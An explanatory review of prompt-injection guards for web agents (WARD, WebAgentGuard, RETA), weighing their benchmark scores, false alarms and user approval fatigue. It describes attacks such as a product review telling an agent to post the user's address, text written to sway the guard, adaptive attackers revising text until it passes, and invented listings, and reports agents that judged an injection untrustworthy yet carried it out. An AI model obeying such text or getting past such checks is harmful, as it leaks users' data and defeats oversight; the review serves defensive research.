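Cao and colleagues also ran WARD alongside the two agents from the WebAgentGuard tests. With either version of WARD, no attack succeeded on any of VPI-Bench's five platforms, including the imitation Messenger and email sites, where WebAgentGuard did worst.

The live test adds limited evidence because its attacks also come from VPI-Bench, and WARD had already flagged all the VPI-Bench pages in the table. It shows that detection carries over to a running agent whose page changes from step to step, but it doesn't test attacks from outside VPI-Bench.

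### How much do the perfect scores prove?

EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP contain only malicious pages, so a guard that flagged every page would score 100% on them. For example, Gemma 3 4B, a small general model from Google, was given only a detection prompt and found 96.96% of the EIA attacks, 92.48% of the VPI-Bench attacks and all of the WASP attacks, more than WebAgentGuard 8B on all three. But it also wrongly flagged about 27% of the benign pages in WARD-Test.

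WARD does not flag everything. It raised few false alarms on WARD-Test, the pop-up set, and ordinary GitLab and Reddit tasks (covered in a later section). A stricter test would add similar but harmless examples to the outside sets. For example, a guard that flags a malicious email in VPI-Bench should also be tested on a harmless email that makes a similar request and fits the user's task. The published tests do not include such pairs for EIA, VPI-Bench or WASP.

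#### Small and repetitive sets

A guard with a perfect score on a small set may also miss some attacks in wider use. If a guard misses a share m of all attacks, its chance of missing none of n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence. For WASP's 84 cases, that rate is about 3.5%, since 0.965⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05. The same calculation gives about 1% for VPI-Bench and 0.2% for EIA.

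These limits are probably too low, because many of the cases resemble each other. WASP's 84 cases cover only 21 attacker goals. If the guard's verdict depended entirely on the goal, the set would contain only 21 independent cases, and a miss rate of up to 13% would still be plausible. EIA's 1,414 cases are almost exactly eight times the 177 steps in the original benchmark, so most of them are probably the same page with the attack in a different position. With 177 independent cases, the limit rises from 0.2% to 1.7%.

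Small test sets also make it hard to rank the weaker guards. WAInjectBench includes 84 WASP texts, and Liu and colleagues calculate that a measured recall of 61% on them could reflect a true recall from 50% to 71%. By the same reasoning, WebAgentGuard 8B's measured recall of 58.33% could reflect a true recall of about 48% to 69%, so its lead over the 4B version on WASP could be due to chance.

#### How unfamiliar are the outside sets?

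Cao and colleagues argue that the outside sets differ from the training data in layout, wording and placement, even when the channel is the same. For example, the pop-ups in the test look different from those in WARD-Base and appear elsewhere on the page. The team acknowledges that the general channel types overlap. Their ablation, which trained the guard on one branch at a time, shows how much that overlap matters. The table gives the 0.8B version's recall after the first stage.

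| Training data | WARD-Test | Pop-up | EIA | VPI-Bench | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated platforms only | 95.33% | 81.17% | 87.84% | 99.35% | 100% |
| Overlays on real pages only | 86.40% | 100% | 100% | 76.47% | 100% |
| Both | 98.80% | 99.74% | 100% | 98.69% | 100% |

A guard trained only on overlays missed 72 of the 306 VPI-Bench cases, and one trained only on simulated platforms missed nearly a fifth of the pop-ups. The 2B version showed the same pattern, with somewhat smaller drops in recall. WARD therefore seems to generalise well to new sites, but less well to kinds of placement missing from its training data. For an attack unlike either branch of that data, a recall of about 75% to 90% may be a better guess.

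That guess could be too pessimistic, because removing a branch also leaves the guard with fewer training pages. The researchers could have separated the two effects by training on both branches while keeping the total number of pages equal to that of one branch. They also report only recall for the ablation, so it is unclear whether either branch reduces false alarms.

#### Who made the tests?

VPI-Bench, WebAgentGuard and WARD have four authors in common, including Tri Cao, the first author of both VPI-Bench and WARD. Cao and colleagues state that none of the outside samples were in the training data, and nothing suggests otherwise. But the team knew VPI-Bench well when it decided what to simulate. The email and messaging platforms it chose match the two VPI-Bench sites where WebAgentGuard missed the largest share of attacks. Building training data to fix a known weakness is sensible, but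 it makes VPI-Bench a weaker test of how the new guard performs on unfamiliar sites.

The pop-up set is also partly the team's own work, since the researchers recreated another group's attack using websites they selected themselves. Only EIA and WASP come from groups that share no authors with WARD, and both are easy for current general models. All six commercial models that Cao and colleagues tested caught every WASP attack, and their recall on EIA ranged from 95% to 100%. VPI-Bench distinguishes better between strong detectors, since the commercial models scored between 85% and 95% on it, but it has the closest ties to WARD.

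### The same guard with different scores

The two papers disagree about how well some guards perform on what are nominally the same sets. The table compares their recall figures.

| Guard and test set | Chen and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard 4B, VPI-Bench | 85.95% | 89.54% |
| WebAgentGuard 8B, VPI-Bench | 87.58% | 78.10% |
| WebAgentGuard 4B, EIA | 95.69% | 95.47% |
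| WebAgentGuard 8B, EIA | 93.71% | 84.72% |
| WebAgentGuard 4B, pop-up | 70.55% | 37.55% |
| WebAgentGuard 8B, pop-up | 90.18% | 76.14% |
| Prompt Guard 2, VPI-Bench | 0% | 7.52% |
| Prompt Guard 2, EIA | 92.79% | 0.85% |

The pop-up figures come from different sets of pages. The published percentages imply that about 48% of the pages in Chen and colleagues' set were malicious, compared with exactly half in the later set. A difference in difficulty between the sets could explain the lower scores.

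Differences in test-set size cannot explain the gaps between the two papers' results on VPI-Bench and EIA. The VPI-Bench percentages in both papers correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 306. WebAgentGuard 8B caught 268 in one test and 239 in the other. The EIA percentages fit 1,415 cases in the earlier paper and 1,414 in the later one. Both teams also say they used the samples provided by the benchmarks' creators.

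Page processing is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues remove tag attributes and keep only the tags that display text. Cao and colleagues extract the text and keep the tag names to preserve some of the page's structure. If Cao and colleagues gave WebAgentGuard pages in WARD's format, the input was unlike its training data, and the comparison would be unfair to it. They do not say which format they used. The prompts, software settings or released model weights could also have differed.

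Prompt Guard 2's scores on EIA are an extreme case of the sensitivity to input that other text detectors showed earlier. In WAInjectBench, where it received short passages instead of whole pages, it flagged all 62 EIA texts with explicit instructions and none of the 186 without. A processing step that removed or broke up those instructions could therefore cut its detection rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero, but the attacks must still have been recognisable in Cao and colleagues' input, because PromptArmor found 99% of them there. The problem may instead have been how the small classifier handled long pages, for instance if the page was cut off before the attack or split into pieces. Neither paper describes this step.

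WARD has higher recall than WebAgentGuard 8B on VPI-Bench whichever figure is right, by 12 points with the earlier figure and 22 points with the later one. It is less clear which version of WebAgentGuard is better, since the 8B version leads on VPI-Bench in one paper and the 4B version leads in the other.

No outside group appears to have published a test of either guard, though an independent test could settle much of this. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists the papers by Chen and colleagues and Cao and colleagues for 2026, but peer reviewers rarely rerun experiments. Outsiders can test the 2B version of WARD because the *WARD-2b* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, offers it for download with its prompt and the code to run it.

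### Attacks outside the training data

WARD's training attacks all contain words or images that a person could interpret. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may therefore fail against WebInject, which changes a page's pixels imperceptibly. They consider such attacks less realistic because the attacker must have access to the agent's model or a similar one, control how the page appears, and adjust the attack separately for each page.

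That argument is weaker for VWA-Adv, in which an ordinary user uploads an altered product image. According to Liu and colleagues, one variant of VWA-Adv does not require access to the captioning model it targets. They also combined five existing image detectors, counting an image as caught if any one flagged it. The combination caught 29% of the altered product images and 12% of the screenshots that contained them, and wrongly flagged 14% of benign images. Cao and colleagues report no results for WARD on either WebInject or VWA-Adv.

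WARD can also miss false information that is visible on the page. Cao and colleagues describe a test on Kleinanzeigen, a German classifieds site, where the user wanted the first ten listings for used city bikes in Berlin under €200. The attack added a search-assistant box with ten invented listings in the format the user had requested, and WARD labelled the page benign. The box contained no suspicious command and seemed to help with the task, so an agent could have copied the list into its answer.

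This attack came from a stress test in which an attacking model kept revising its text (see the next section). Cao and colleagues argue that a guard trained to flag such boxes would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, because legitimate sites often offer summaries and recommendations. A guard that checks only a single page also cannot tell whether the ten bike listings exist, whereas the agent could compare them with the site's real search results.

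## What happens when the page addresses the guard?

A guard model reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can write text for the guard too. A guard-directed injection is text written to change the guard's verdict rather than the agent's behaviour. The review on the laptop-bag page could contain both an instruction for the agent to post the user's address and text meant to make the guard label the page benign. The guard must read both because its job is to examine the whole page, and like the agent, it is a language model that can be swayed by what it reads.

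Fooling the guard does limited damage because the guard has no tools. It cannot click, type or open a URL, and the software around it reads only its label, then releases or holds back the agent's action. If the guard misses an attack, the attack still has to work on the agent. An attacker could also try to make the guard flag a harmless page, which would interrupt the user's task but would not disclose the address.

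This limit depends on how the developer connects the two models. If the software passes the guard's written analysis to the agent, text from the page could reach the agent by a second route. A user who trusts the guard may also watch the agent less closely than a user without one.

### When the guard and the agent fail together

An attack succeeds only if the guard misses it and the agent obeys it:

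P(success) = P(guard misses) × P(agent obeys, given that the guard missed).

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. Without the guard, the agent would obey 300 of them (30%), and the guard misses 50 (5%). If the two failures are independent, the agent obeys 30% of the 50 missed attacks, so 15 succeed, or 1.5% of the total. If the agent would obey all 50, the success rate is 5%, which is the maximum because the guard stops the other 950.

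Content aimed at the guard raises the guard's miss rate. In one test described below, a guard missed 77% of malicious pages. With the same agent, which is fooled by 30% of attacks when there is no guard, attacks would succeed 23% of the time if the two systems fail independently, and up to 30% of the time if the guard misses the same pages that fool the agent.

Detector tests usually measure only one part of this risk, which is whether an attack gets past the guard. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, counts an attack as successful when the detector lets it through. It deliberately excludes any later harm, because that harm depends on the model that receives the text.

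Two models of similar design might fail together because they learned from similar data. Both may mistake the same text for a routine notice. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an example in which three detectors all missed a harmlessly worded instruction placed inside a longer document. On a scale from 0 to 1, ProtectAI's detector gave it a score of 0.070, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 gave it 0.005 and 0.003.

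The two Meta models are closely related, so their agreement is unsurprising. ProtectAI's detector comes from another developer and apparently failed for a different reason. The surrounding document lowered its score, while Prompt Guard 2 responded mainly to how harmful the content was. Choosing a guard from a different company therefore does not ensure that the guards will fail independently. But all three are small text classifiers, so the experiment does not show how often a guard and an agent fail on the same page.

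A model used as both agent and guard can fail on different attacks in each role. *BrowseSafe++* found that some models recognise an injection when asked to detect it but still follow it when acting as agents. For example, if a model obeyed 30% of attacks as an agent and missed a quarter of those as the guard, 7.5% of attacks would succeed.

An attacker can also make the failures coincide, even if they were independent at first, by trying many texts and keeping only those that both pass the guard and redirect the agent. The 1.5% estimate is therefore least reliable against an attacker who can test the whole system.

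### Two tests of WebAgentGuard

Chen and colleagues tested whether instructions addressed to WebAgentGuard could manipulate it. They added one fixed instruction to the code of malicious pages from EIA and VPI-Bench, at the start of the code in one run and at the end in another. Recall stayed between 90.17% and 100%, and they concluded that the guard was resilient to direct manipulation.

Cao and colleagues later ran a similar test with different, less conspicuous content, which their preliminary experiments had suggested was harder to detect. When this content was in the page code, WebAgentGuard 8B's recall on WARD-Test fell from 85.20% to 22.93%. The two teams also used two of the same test sets, so their results for the 8B version can be compared directly.

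| Test and content added to the page code | Recall on EIA | Recall on VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard paper: nothing | 93.71% | 87.58% |
| WebAgentGuard paper: fixed instruction at the start | 96.40% | 100% |
| WebAgentGuard paper: fixed instruction at the end | 90.17% | 100% |
| WARD paper: nothing | 84.72% | 78.10% |
| WARD paper: less conspicuous content | 26.80% | 51.31% |

The papers' results differ by about nine points even when nothing is added, possibly because the pages were processed differently. That difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 60 points on EIA, so the added content must account for most of it.

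In the earlier test, the added instruction often helped the guard. WebAgentGuard 8B missed 38 of the 306 VPI-Bench pages without the instruction and caught all of them with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the guard treated the overt command as a sign of malice, which is probably right. The test therefore showed that this instruction was easy to notice, but not how the guard would respond to text it did not recognise as an attack.

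Testing on hundreds of pages does not solve this problem, because they all contained the same instruction and so tested only one attack on the guard. An attacker can study the defence before choosing a text, and needs to find only one that works.

The effect of guard-directed content also varied with its placement, without a consistent pattern. On WARD-Test, WebAgentGuard 8B's recall was 67.67% when the content was only in the screenshot and 76.13% when it was in both the screenshot and the page code. On the pop-up set, recall was lowest, at 35.57%, when the content was in both places. A developer who tested only one placement could therefore badly misjudge the guard.

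### Training the guard on text aimed at it

WARD's second training stage teaches the guard to treat text addressed to it as evidence of an attack. Cao and colleagues took 10,500 malicious samples from the first stage and added guard-directed content to each. The original attack was in the page code in a third of the samples, in the screenshot in another third, and in both in the rest, and the added content went in the same place as the attack. They also included 10,500 benign samples from matching sites so that the guard would not start flagging everything.

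Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning for these samples using the same loop of attempts and hints as before, with an added hint that the page might contain text aimed at the guard. The researchers then continued supervised fine-tuning for one pass through the 21,000 samples. The guard's input and output formats stayed the same, so it learned to describe the text aimed at it in its analysis and still label the page malicious.

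The guard had not learned this in the first stage. The table gives its average recall across the five test sets when each malicious page also contained content addressed to the guard.

| Guard | Content in page code | Content in screenshot | Content in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD 0.8B, first stage only | 62.18% | 89.14% | 65.83% |
| WARD 2B, first stage only | 69.00% | 77.08% | 41.34% |
| Either version after the second stage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

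After the first stage, both versions detected nearly all the ordinary attacks, so high recall on those attacks was little evidence of resistance to guard-directed content. The larger version was not consistently safer. With guard-directed content in both places, it caught only 17.32% of the VPI-Bench attacks, while the smaller one caught 50.98%.

#### What the perfect scores leave open

The thirty perfect scores cover two models, five test sets and three placements, but Cao and colleagues tested WARD with only one text. That text was not among the nine used in training, which rules out simple memorisation of the wording. However, the same team wrote all ten texts, with the same idea of what an attack on a guard looks like. The scores would be stronger evidence of generality if they came from thirty texts written by unrelated groups.

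The training data also lets the guard learn a shortcut, which is to treat any text addressed to it as an attack. In the first stage, every malicious insertion had a harmless counterpart in the same position, but in the second, guard-directed text appears only on malicious pages. The shortcut works well when the text is part of an attack and the guard recognises it. However, it may cause false alarms on articles about prompt injection that quote examples, and it offers no protection against kinds of guard-directed text that the guard does not recognise.

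A detector's score can be misleading when the test material is familiar from training. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) re-tested fifteen other small detectors on three benchmarks. At thresholds that limited false alarms to 1%, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, where agents work with simulated bank accounts, calendars and messages. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

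The form of the training inputs mattered more than the exact wording of the attacks. PIGuard's training data included 53 of 62 attack instructions from another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside database records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Testing a detector on new wording alone is therefore a weak test, since it may do just as well when the form is familiar, yet miss attacks from its own training data when they appear in a new form.

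Liu's results for the Horizon-Labs detector were more encouraging. It shared no training data with any of the benchmarks, but it had learned from inputs that resembled an agent's. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Training on realistic inputs can thus carry over to other people's tests, and WARD's recorded web pages may offer the same advantage. However, the detectors Liu tested read only text, and Liu did not test attacks aimed at the detectors themselves.

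### Training against an attacker that adapts

The nine training texts are fixed, but a real attacker can revise a text after the guard catches it. WARD's third training stage prepares the guard for this kind of adaptive attack by having three models take turns.

1. An attacker model, Gemini 3 Flash, receives a page, a goal and a place for the text, and writes an attack. It keeps a record of earlier attempts and of how the guard responded.
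2. A validator, also Gemini 3 Flash, checks that the text serves the goal, fits the page and could plausibly redirect an agent.
3. The guard judges the pages that the validator accepts. If it labels one benign, the page joins the training data for the next round.

The validator matters because the easiest way to get text past a guard is to write something harmless. If harmless texts counted as successful attacks, the guard would be trained to flag harmless pages. But no agent is run, so the validator only estimates whether one would obey the text.

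The attacker gets up to five attempts per sample and stops after ten successes on a site. With 49 real addresses and four simulated platforms, the third stage collects at most about 530 successful attacks, compared with 86,783 malicious samples in the first stage. Cao and colleagues divided the sites into three groups and retrained the guard after collecting attacks on each group, so later attacks had to get past a stronger guard. They added benign pages in proportion.

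#### Partial credit for the right label

The retraining uses GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same page. WARD writes six answers, and each receives one of three rewards:

- 1 for the correct label and the correct location of the attack;
- 0.5 for the correct label with the wrong location;
- 0 for the wrong label.

Suppose the laptop-bag review got past the guard and the instruction was only in the page code. An answer that flags the page and identifies the page code as the instruction's location gets a reward of 1. One that flags the page but identifies the screenshot as the location gets 0.5. The formula from the earlier section then converts the rewards into advantages.

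| Rewards for the six answers | Advantage of a 1 | Advantage of a 0.5 | Advantage of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none in group | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | none in group |

In the second row, one answer reaches the right label imperfectly, and training strongly reinforces it because the other five failed. In the third row, all six labels are right, but the guard still learns to locate the attack. WebAgentGuard's all-or-nothing reward would score those six answers equally if they were correctly formatted, so the guard would learn nothing from them. Partial credit does not help when all six labels are wrong, which may happen with attacks the guard has just missed.

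#### Results after ten attempts

Cao and colleagues then ran the same attacker on sites from WARD-Test, with up to ten attempts per sample instead of five. The table gives the share of samples on which at least one attempt got past the guard.

| Guard | Before the third stage | After the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| WARD 0.8B | 28.75% | 5.62% |
| WARD 2B | 21.88% | 3.12% |

The third stage clearly helped, because both attack success rates fell by at least four-fifths. The percentages fit a test of 160 samples, with attacks getting past the smaller guard on nine and the larger on five. With so few successful attacks, the true rates could plausibly be about 3% to 10% for the smaller guard and 1% to 7% for the larger, and the difference between them could be chance.

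The rates after five attempts were close to zero, so most of the successes came later. The researchers allowed at most ten attempts, but a real attacker may have no limit. Anyone can download the 2B version, so an attacker could test texts on a private copy without a website or an AI company noticing repeated failures.

Cao and colleagues argue that the test was unfamiliar to the guard because the sites were new and the attacker tailored its text to each page and had twice as many attempts as in training. These differences are real, but the attacker and validator were the same model in the same framework, and Gemini 3 Flash had also written the attacks in the first stage. A guard that had learned to recognise Gemini's writing would do well in this test but might do worse against attacks written by another model or a person.

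*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* is an outside evaluation that includes both versions of WARD. It runs a separate adaptive search of up to ten rounds against each defence, then runs each selected page three more times with a working agent to measure what the agent does as well as what the guard misses.

#### A different attacker and different tasks

In a second test, described earlier, Cao and colleagues used a different attacker, GPT-5.1, which rewrote text injections and got past PromptArmor in 92% of samples. It got past WARD 0.8B in 3.23% of samples and WARD 2B in 3.08%. The test ran in PIArena, a framework for testing injection defences, and WARD received the documents as page text, without screenshots.

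PIArena is better evidence that WARD recognises more than Gemini's style, because its attacker, framework and tasks all differ from those in training. Attack success rates also varied little across the 13 datasets, from 0% to 9%.

However, the results include no false positive rate for WARD on clean versions of these documents. WARD rarely flags ordinary web pages, but it may flag other text more often. Liu found that one ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of benign web pages but 66.9% of the benign records in τ-bench. If WARD flags unfamiliar documents as readily, it would stop nearly all the attacks without distinguishing them from harmless text. Testing WARD on the clean versions would show whether this is the case.

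### Does the action serve the user's task?

A guard trained on more attacks still judges text that the attacker controls and can reword indefinitely, but the attacker cannot change what the user asked for. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on a 2025 finding by Nasr and colleagues that adaptive attacks overcame many published defences. They argue that a defence should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task, rather than whether text resembles an injection.

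Their defence, RETA, trains the agent itself rather than adding a separate guard. Before each tool call, the agent writes out a check in which it identifies anything in the latest data meant to redirect it and confirms that the planned action follows from the user's request alone. On the laptop-bag page, the agent would have to explain how posting an address in a question box helps find the cheapest bag.

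In the first stage of training, an attacker model learns to redirect an undefended agent, with one reward for success and another for using strategies that differ from earlier ones. The agent then trains on the successful attacks, with separate rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning as required. The training tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life, while the main tests use AgentDojo's messaging, banking, office and travel tasks.

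He et al. compared RETA with seven other defences, using fixed attacks on 420 cases and six adaptive attacks on 40. The table gives average results for agents based on Qwen3-4B. The Meta-SecAlign defence also trains the agent, in its case to ignore instructions in retrieved data.

| Defence | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | User's task completed under adaptive attack | User's task completed without attack |
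|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

PIGuard stopped most of the fixed attacks but gave no protection against the adaptive ones. The undefended agent was already vulnerable in all 40 adaptive cases, which could exaggerate the difference. But without a defence, the fixed and adaptive attacks had almost the same average success rate, so the choice of cases is unlikely to explain all of the drop in PIGuard's protection.

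RETA's advantage was much smaller on the second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 9 of 240 runs (3.75%) with RETA and 12 of 240 (5.00%) with Meta-SecAlign. No single adaptive attack succeeded against RETA more than 7.5% of the time on either model, but 7.5% is only 3 cases out of 40, and the true rate could be as high as about 20%. On Qwen3-4B, RETA was more secure, but the agent's completion rate for the user's tasks under adaptive attack was 13 percentage points lower than with Meta-SecAlign.

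#### Reasoning or more varied training?

It is unclear how much of RETA's success comes from the task check, and against an attacker that adapts, the variety of the training attacks seems to matter at least as much. In one experiment, adding the written check to supervised fine-tuning lowered the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. It lowered the success rate of an adaptive attack from 40.0% to 27.5%, a difference of five cases out of 40. In a separate experiment, replacing fixed training attacks with RETA's more varied ones lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 50.0% to 17.5%. Adding the reasoning check and the combined rewards lowered it further, to 7.5%.

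This bears on WARD's third stage. In a pilot by He and colleagues, an attacker rewarded only for success settled on two kinds of text. After the agent trained on them, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. WARD's attacker differs in that it writes for each page and receives feedback on failures as well as successes. But nothing in its procedure explicitly rewards variety, and Cao and colleagues do not measure how varied its attacks were.

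#### Can a guard make the same check?

WebAgentGuard and WARD also receive the user's instruction, so they can already check whether the page's content fits the task. However, they do not receive the agent's planned action, which RETA's check requires. He and colleagues tested detectors that differ from these guards, and nobody appears to have compared RETA with either guard on the same tasks.

Telling a model what the user wants is not enough to make it catch injections reliably. Liu gave two general models the user's request and a tool's output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something else. With false alarms limited to 1%, the models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detector. These models had no special training for the question, whereas RETA trains the agent to use the answer.

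A model can also reason correctly and then act against its conclusion. In some of RETA's remaining failures, the agent wrote that the attacker's request was untrustworthy and then carried it out. Chen and colleagues saw a similar error in WebAgentGuard, which sometimes identified an injection and then labelled the page benign. In other RETA failures, the agent rejected data it needed. A shopping agent has to use the price on a stranger's page, even though it should not obey instructions there.

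A task check is also unlikely to catch an attack that supplies false information instead of a new goal. An agent that copied the invented bicycle listings from the German classifieds site would pass the check, because the user asked for ten listings.

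## What do false alarms and delays cost?

Ordinary web pages are full of instructions. A support page includes steps for opening the settings and clearing the browser's history, a cookie notice requires a click before the article appears, an advertisement includes a prompt to sign up today, and a software project's front page lists commands to run. A guard that flagged every instruction would stop the agent on most sites, so it has the harder job of detecting whether someone wrote the text to divert the agent from the user's task.

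Knowing the user's task helps, but some text is still borderline. A banner for the shop's loyalty scheme is meant to draw a shopper away from the bag, but it is ordinary advertising, and the agent can ignore it.

### False alarms on ordinary tasks

Cao and colleagues measured false alarms on WebArena, a benchmark of everyday tasks on six simulated websites. They assumed all of its pages are benign, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. An agent using GPT-4o took 7,605 steps over 802 tasks, about 9.5 per task. The table gives the share of steps each guard flagged and the share of tasks the agent no longer completed with the guard in place.

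| Site | WebAgentGuard 8B: steps flagged | WebAgentGuard 8B: tasks lost | WARD 0.8B: steps flagged | WARD 0.8B: tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 19.55% | 16.28% | 0.31% | 1.55% |
| GitLab | 18.46% | 7.35% | 0.49% | 0% |
| Shop administration | 11.37% | 6.52% | 0.07% | 0.54% |
| Shopping | 11.31% | 5.73% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Map | 6.20% | 3.91% | 0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 4.62% | 8.70% | 0% | 0% |
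| All | 13.12% | 7.88% | 0.26% | 0.37% |

WebAgentGuard 8B flagged about 1,000 harmless steps and WARD 0.8B about 20. The smaller WebAgentGuard did better than the larger one, with 7.17% of steps flagged and 5.91% of tasks lost. Results were similar with two other agents, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash.

The losses are probably percentages of all tasks, since Reddit's 16.28% matches 21 tasks out of 129. A guard can only cause a loss on a task the agent would otherwise have completed, so the share of successful tasks a user loses can be higher than these percentages. If an agent completes 40% of tasks without a guard, a loss of 7.88 percentage points is about a fifth of its successes.

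WebAgentGuard's false-alarm rate was much lower in earlier tests. The 8B version flagged none of the 500 benign pages in its own test set and about 1.3% of those in WARD-Test, a tenth of its rate on WebArena. It did worst on Reddit and GitLab, where users often write requests to each other. Its GPT-5 training pages covered social networks and programming, but only the malicious ones contained inserted text, which may have taught it to flag any request that looks out of place. WARD, by contrast, was also trained on harmless insertions. Cao and colleagues may also have given WebAgentGuard the pages in an unfamiliar format, which could explain part of the gap.

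Chen and colleagues had run their own WebArena test with WebAgentGuard 8B, but only on Shopping and Map. They found a slight drop in completed tasks. The drop was larger on Shopping, which they attribute to that site's longer and more interdependent sequences of actions. The two sites are in the same order in the later figures. But testing only these sites favoured the guard, because it raises the most false alarms on Reddit and GitLab.

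They also simulated a user who confirms a flagged page once, letting the agent continue. This recovered part of the loss. Every page in the test was harmless, so confirming was always correct, and the experiment measured only the benefit of confirmation, not its risk. That risk depends on how much one confirmation covers. If it covers the rest of the task, a malicious page later on gets through. Even if it covers only the flagged page, an attacker can post a malicious comment there afterwards.

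### From one step to a whole task

A low rate per step can become a high rate per task. If the guard wrongly flags a share f of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Over ten steps, WebAgentGuard 8B's false alarm rate of 13.12% per step gives a 1 − 0.8688¹⁰, or about 75%, chance of at least one false alarm. WARD 0.8B's rate of 0.26% gives a chance of about 2.6%. Both chances rise with task length. WARD's reaches 23% over 100 steps, the limit that Cao and colleagues set when they recorded their training pages.

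A guard's errors on one site are probably not independent, because an agent often takes several steps on the same page, and pages on one site share menus, notices and layout. WARD is also deterministic, so it gives the same verdict for the same input. If a guard flagged either every step of a task or none, a rate of 13.12% per step would affect only 13.12% of tasks. The true share of tasks affected for WebAgentGuard 8B is probably between 13.12% and 75%.

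The WebArena results show signs of such clustering. WARD 0.8B flagged 0.31% of Reddit steps with the GPT-4o agent, 0.91% with the Claude agent and 1.84% with the Gemini agent, although all three worked on the same benchmark. A few pages that the guard tends to flag could produce this pattern if some agents spent more steps on them than others.

When false alarms cluster on certain sites, people who never visit those sites aren't affected, but someone who uses one of them every day will get the same alarm repeatedly. Retrying won't help if the page hasn't changed. A single confirmation helps most here because it can prevent many repeated alarms.

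### How many alarms are real?

How far a user can trust an alarm depends on the guard's precision, which falls when attacks are rare. If a share p of pages is malicious and the guard has recall r and false positive rate f, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose one page in 10,000 is malicious and WARD 0.8B catches every malicious page. Among 10,000 pages, it would raise one real alarm and about 26 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms would be real. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of malicious pages, again assuming perfect recall.

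| Malicious pages | Real alarms, WARD 0.8B | Real alarms, WebAgentGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 78,000 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The last row comes from a crawl by Khodayari and colleagues (2026), which *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* cites. They found 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 78,000. This rate is a rough guide at best, because agents do not visit addresses at random, attackers have reason to choose sites that agents use, and many of the injections Google found when it ran its own search were pranks or harmless notes. A user whose agent reads email and forums may face a much higher rate.

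If one page in 10,000 is malicious, a guard would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, 26 times lower than WARD's, for half its alarms to be real. Researchers would need to test more than 7,605 steps to confirm a rate that low, because a guard that raised no false alarms in 7,605 independent steps could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.04%.

### Asking the user

When the guard flags a page, WebAgentGuard's action gateway asks the user to decide. If most flags are false alarms, the user soon learns that "approve" is nearly always the right answer, so a real attack looks to them like another false alarm.

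No study seems to have tested how people respond to a web guard, but several have examined how people supervise other agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

The same article describes a controlled experiment with 1,053 sessions. In each session, a paid tester received one prompt for a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still,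 the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that 113 people from outside the software industry were more cautious. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight routine actions and asked about the other ten, including the seven excessive ones. That group approved 46.1% of the seven, so cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not make people more careful.

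These approval rates partly reflect how helpful some of the excessive actions looked. In the group that decided on everything, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. People also refused some actions that the task required, so asking the user can add errors as well as correct the guard's.

Yan's participants refused about 60% of the excessive actions, while participants in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Part of the difference may be that danger was rare in Anthropic's experiment, whereas more than a third of Yan's prompts concerned something the user hadn't asked for. Yan also described each action in plain language, while a shell command takes skill to read. With a web guard, real alarms would be rare, as in Anthropic's experiment.

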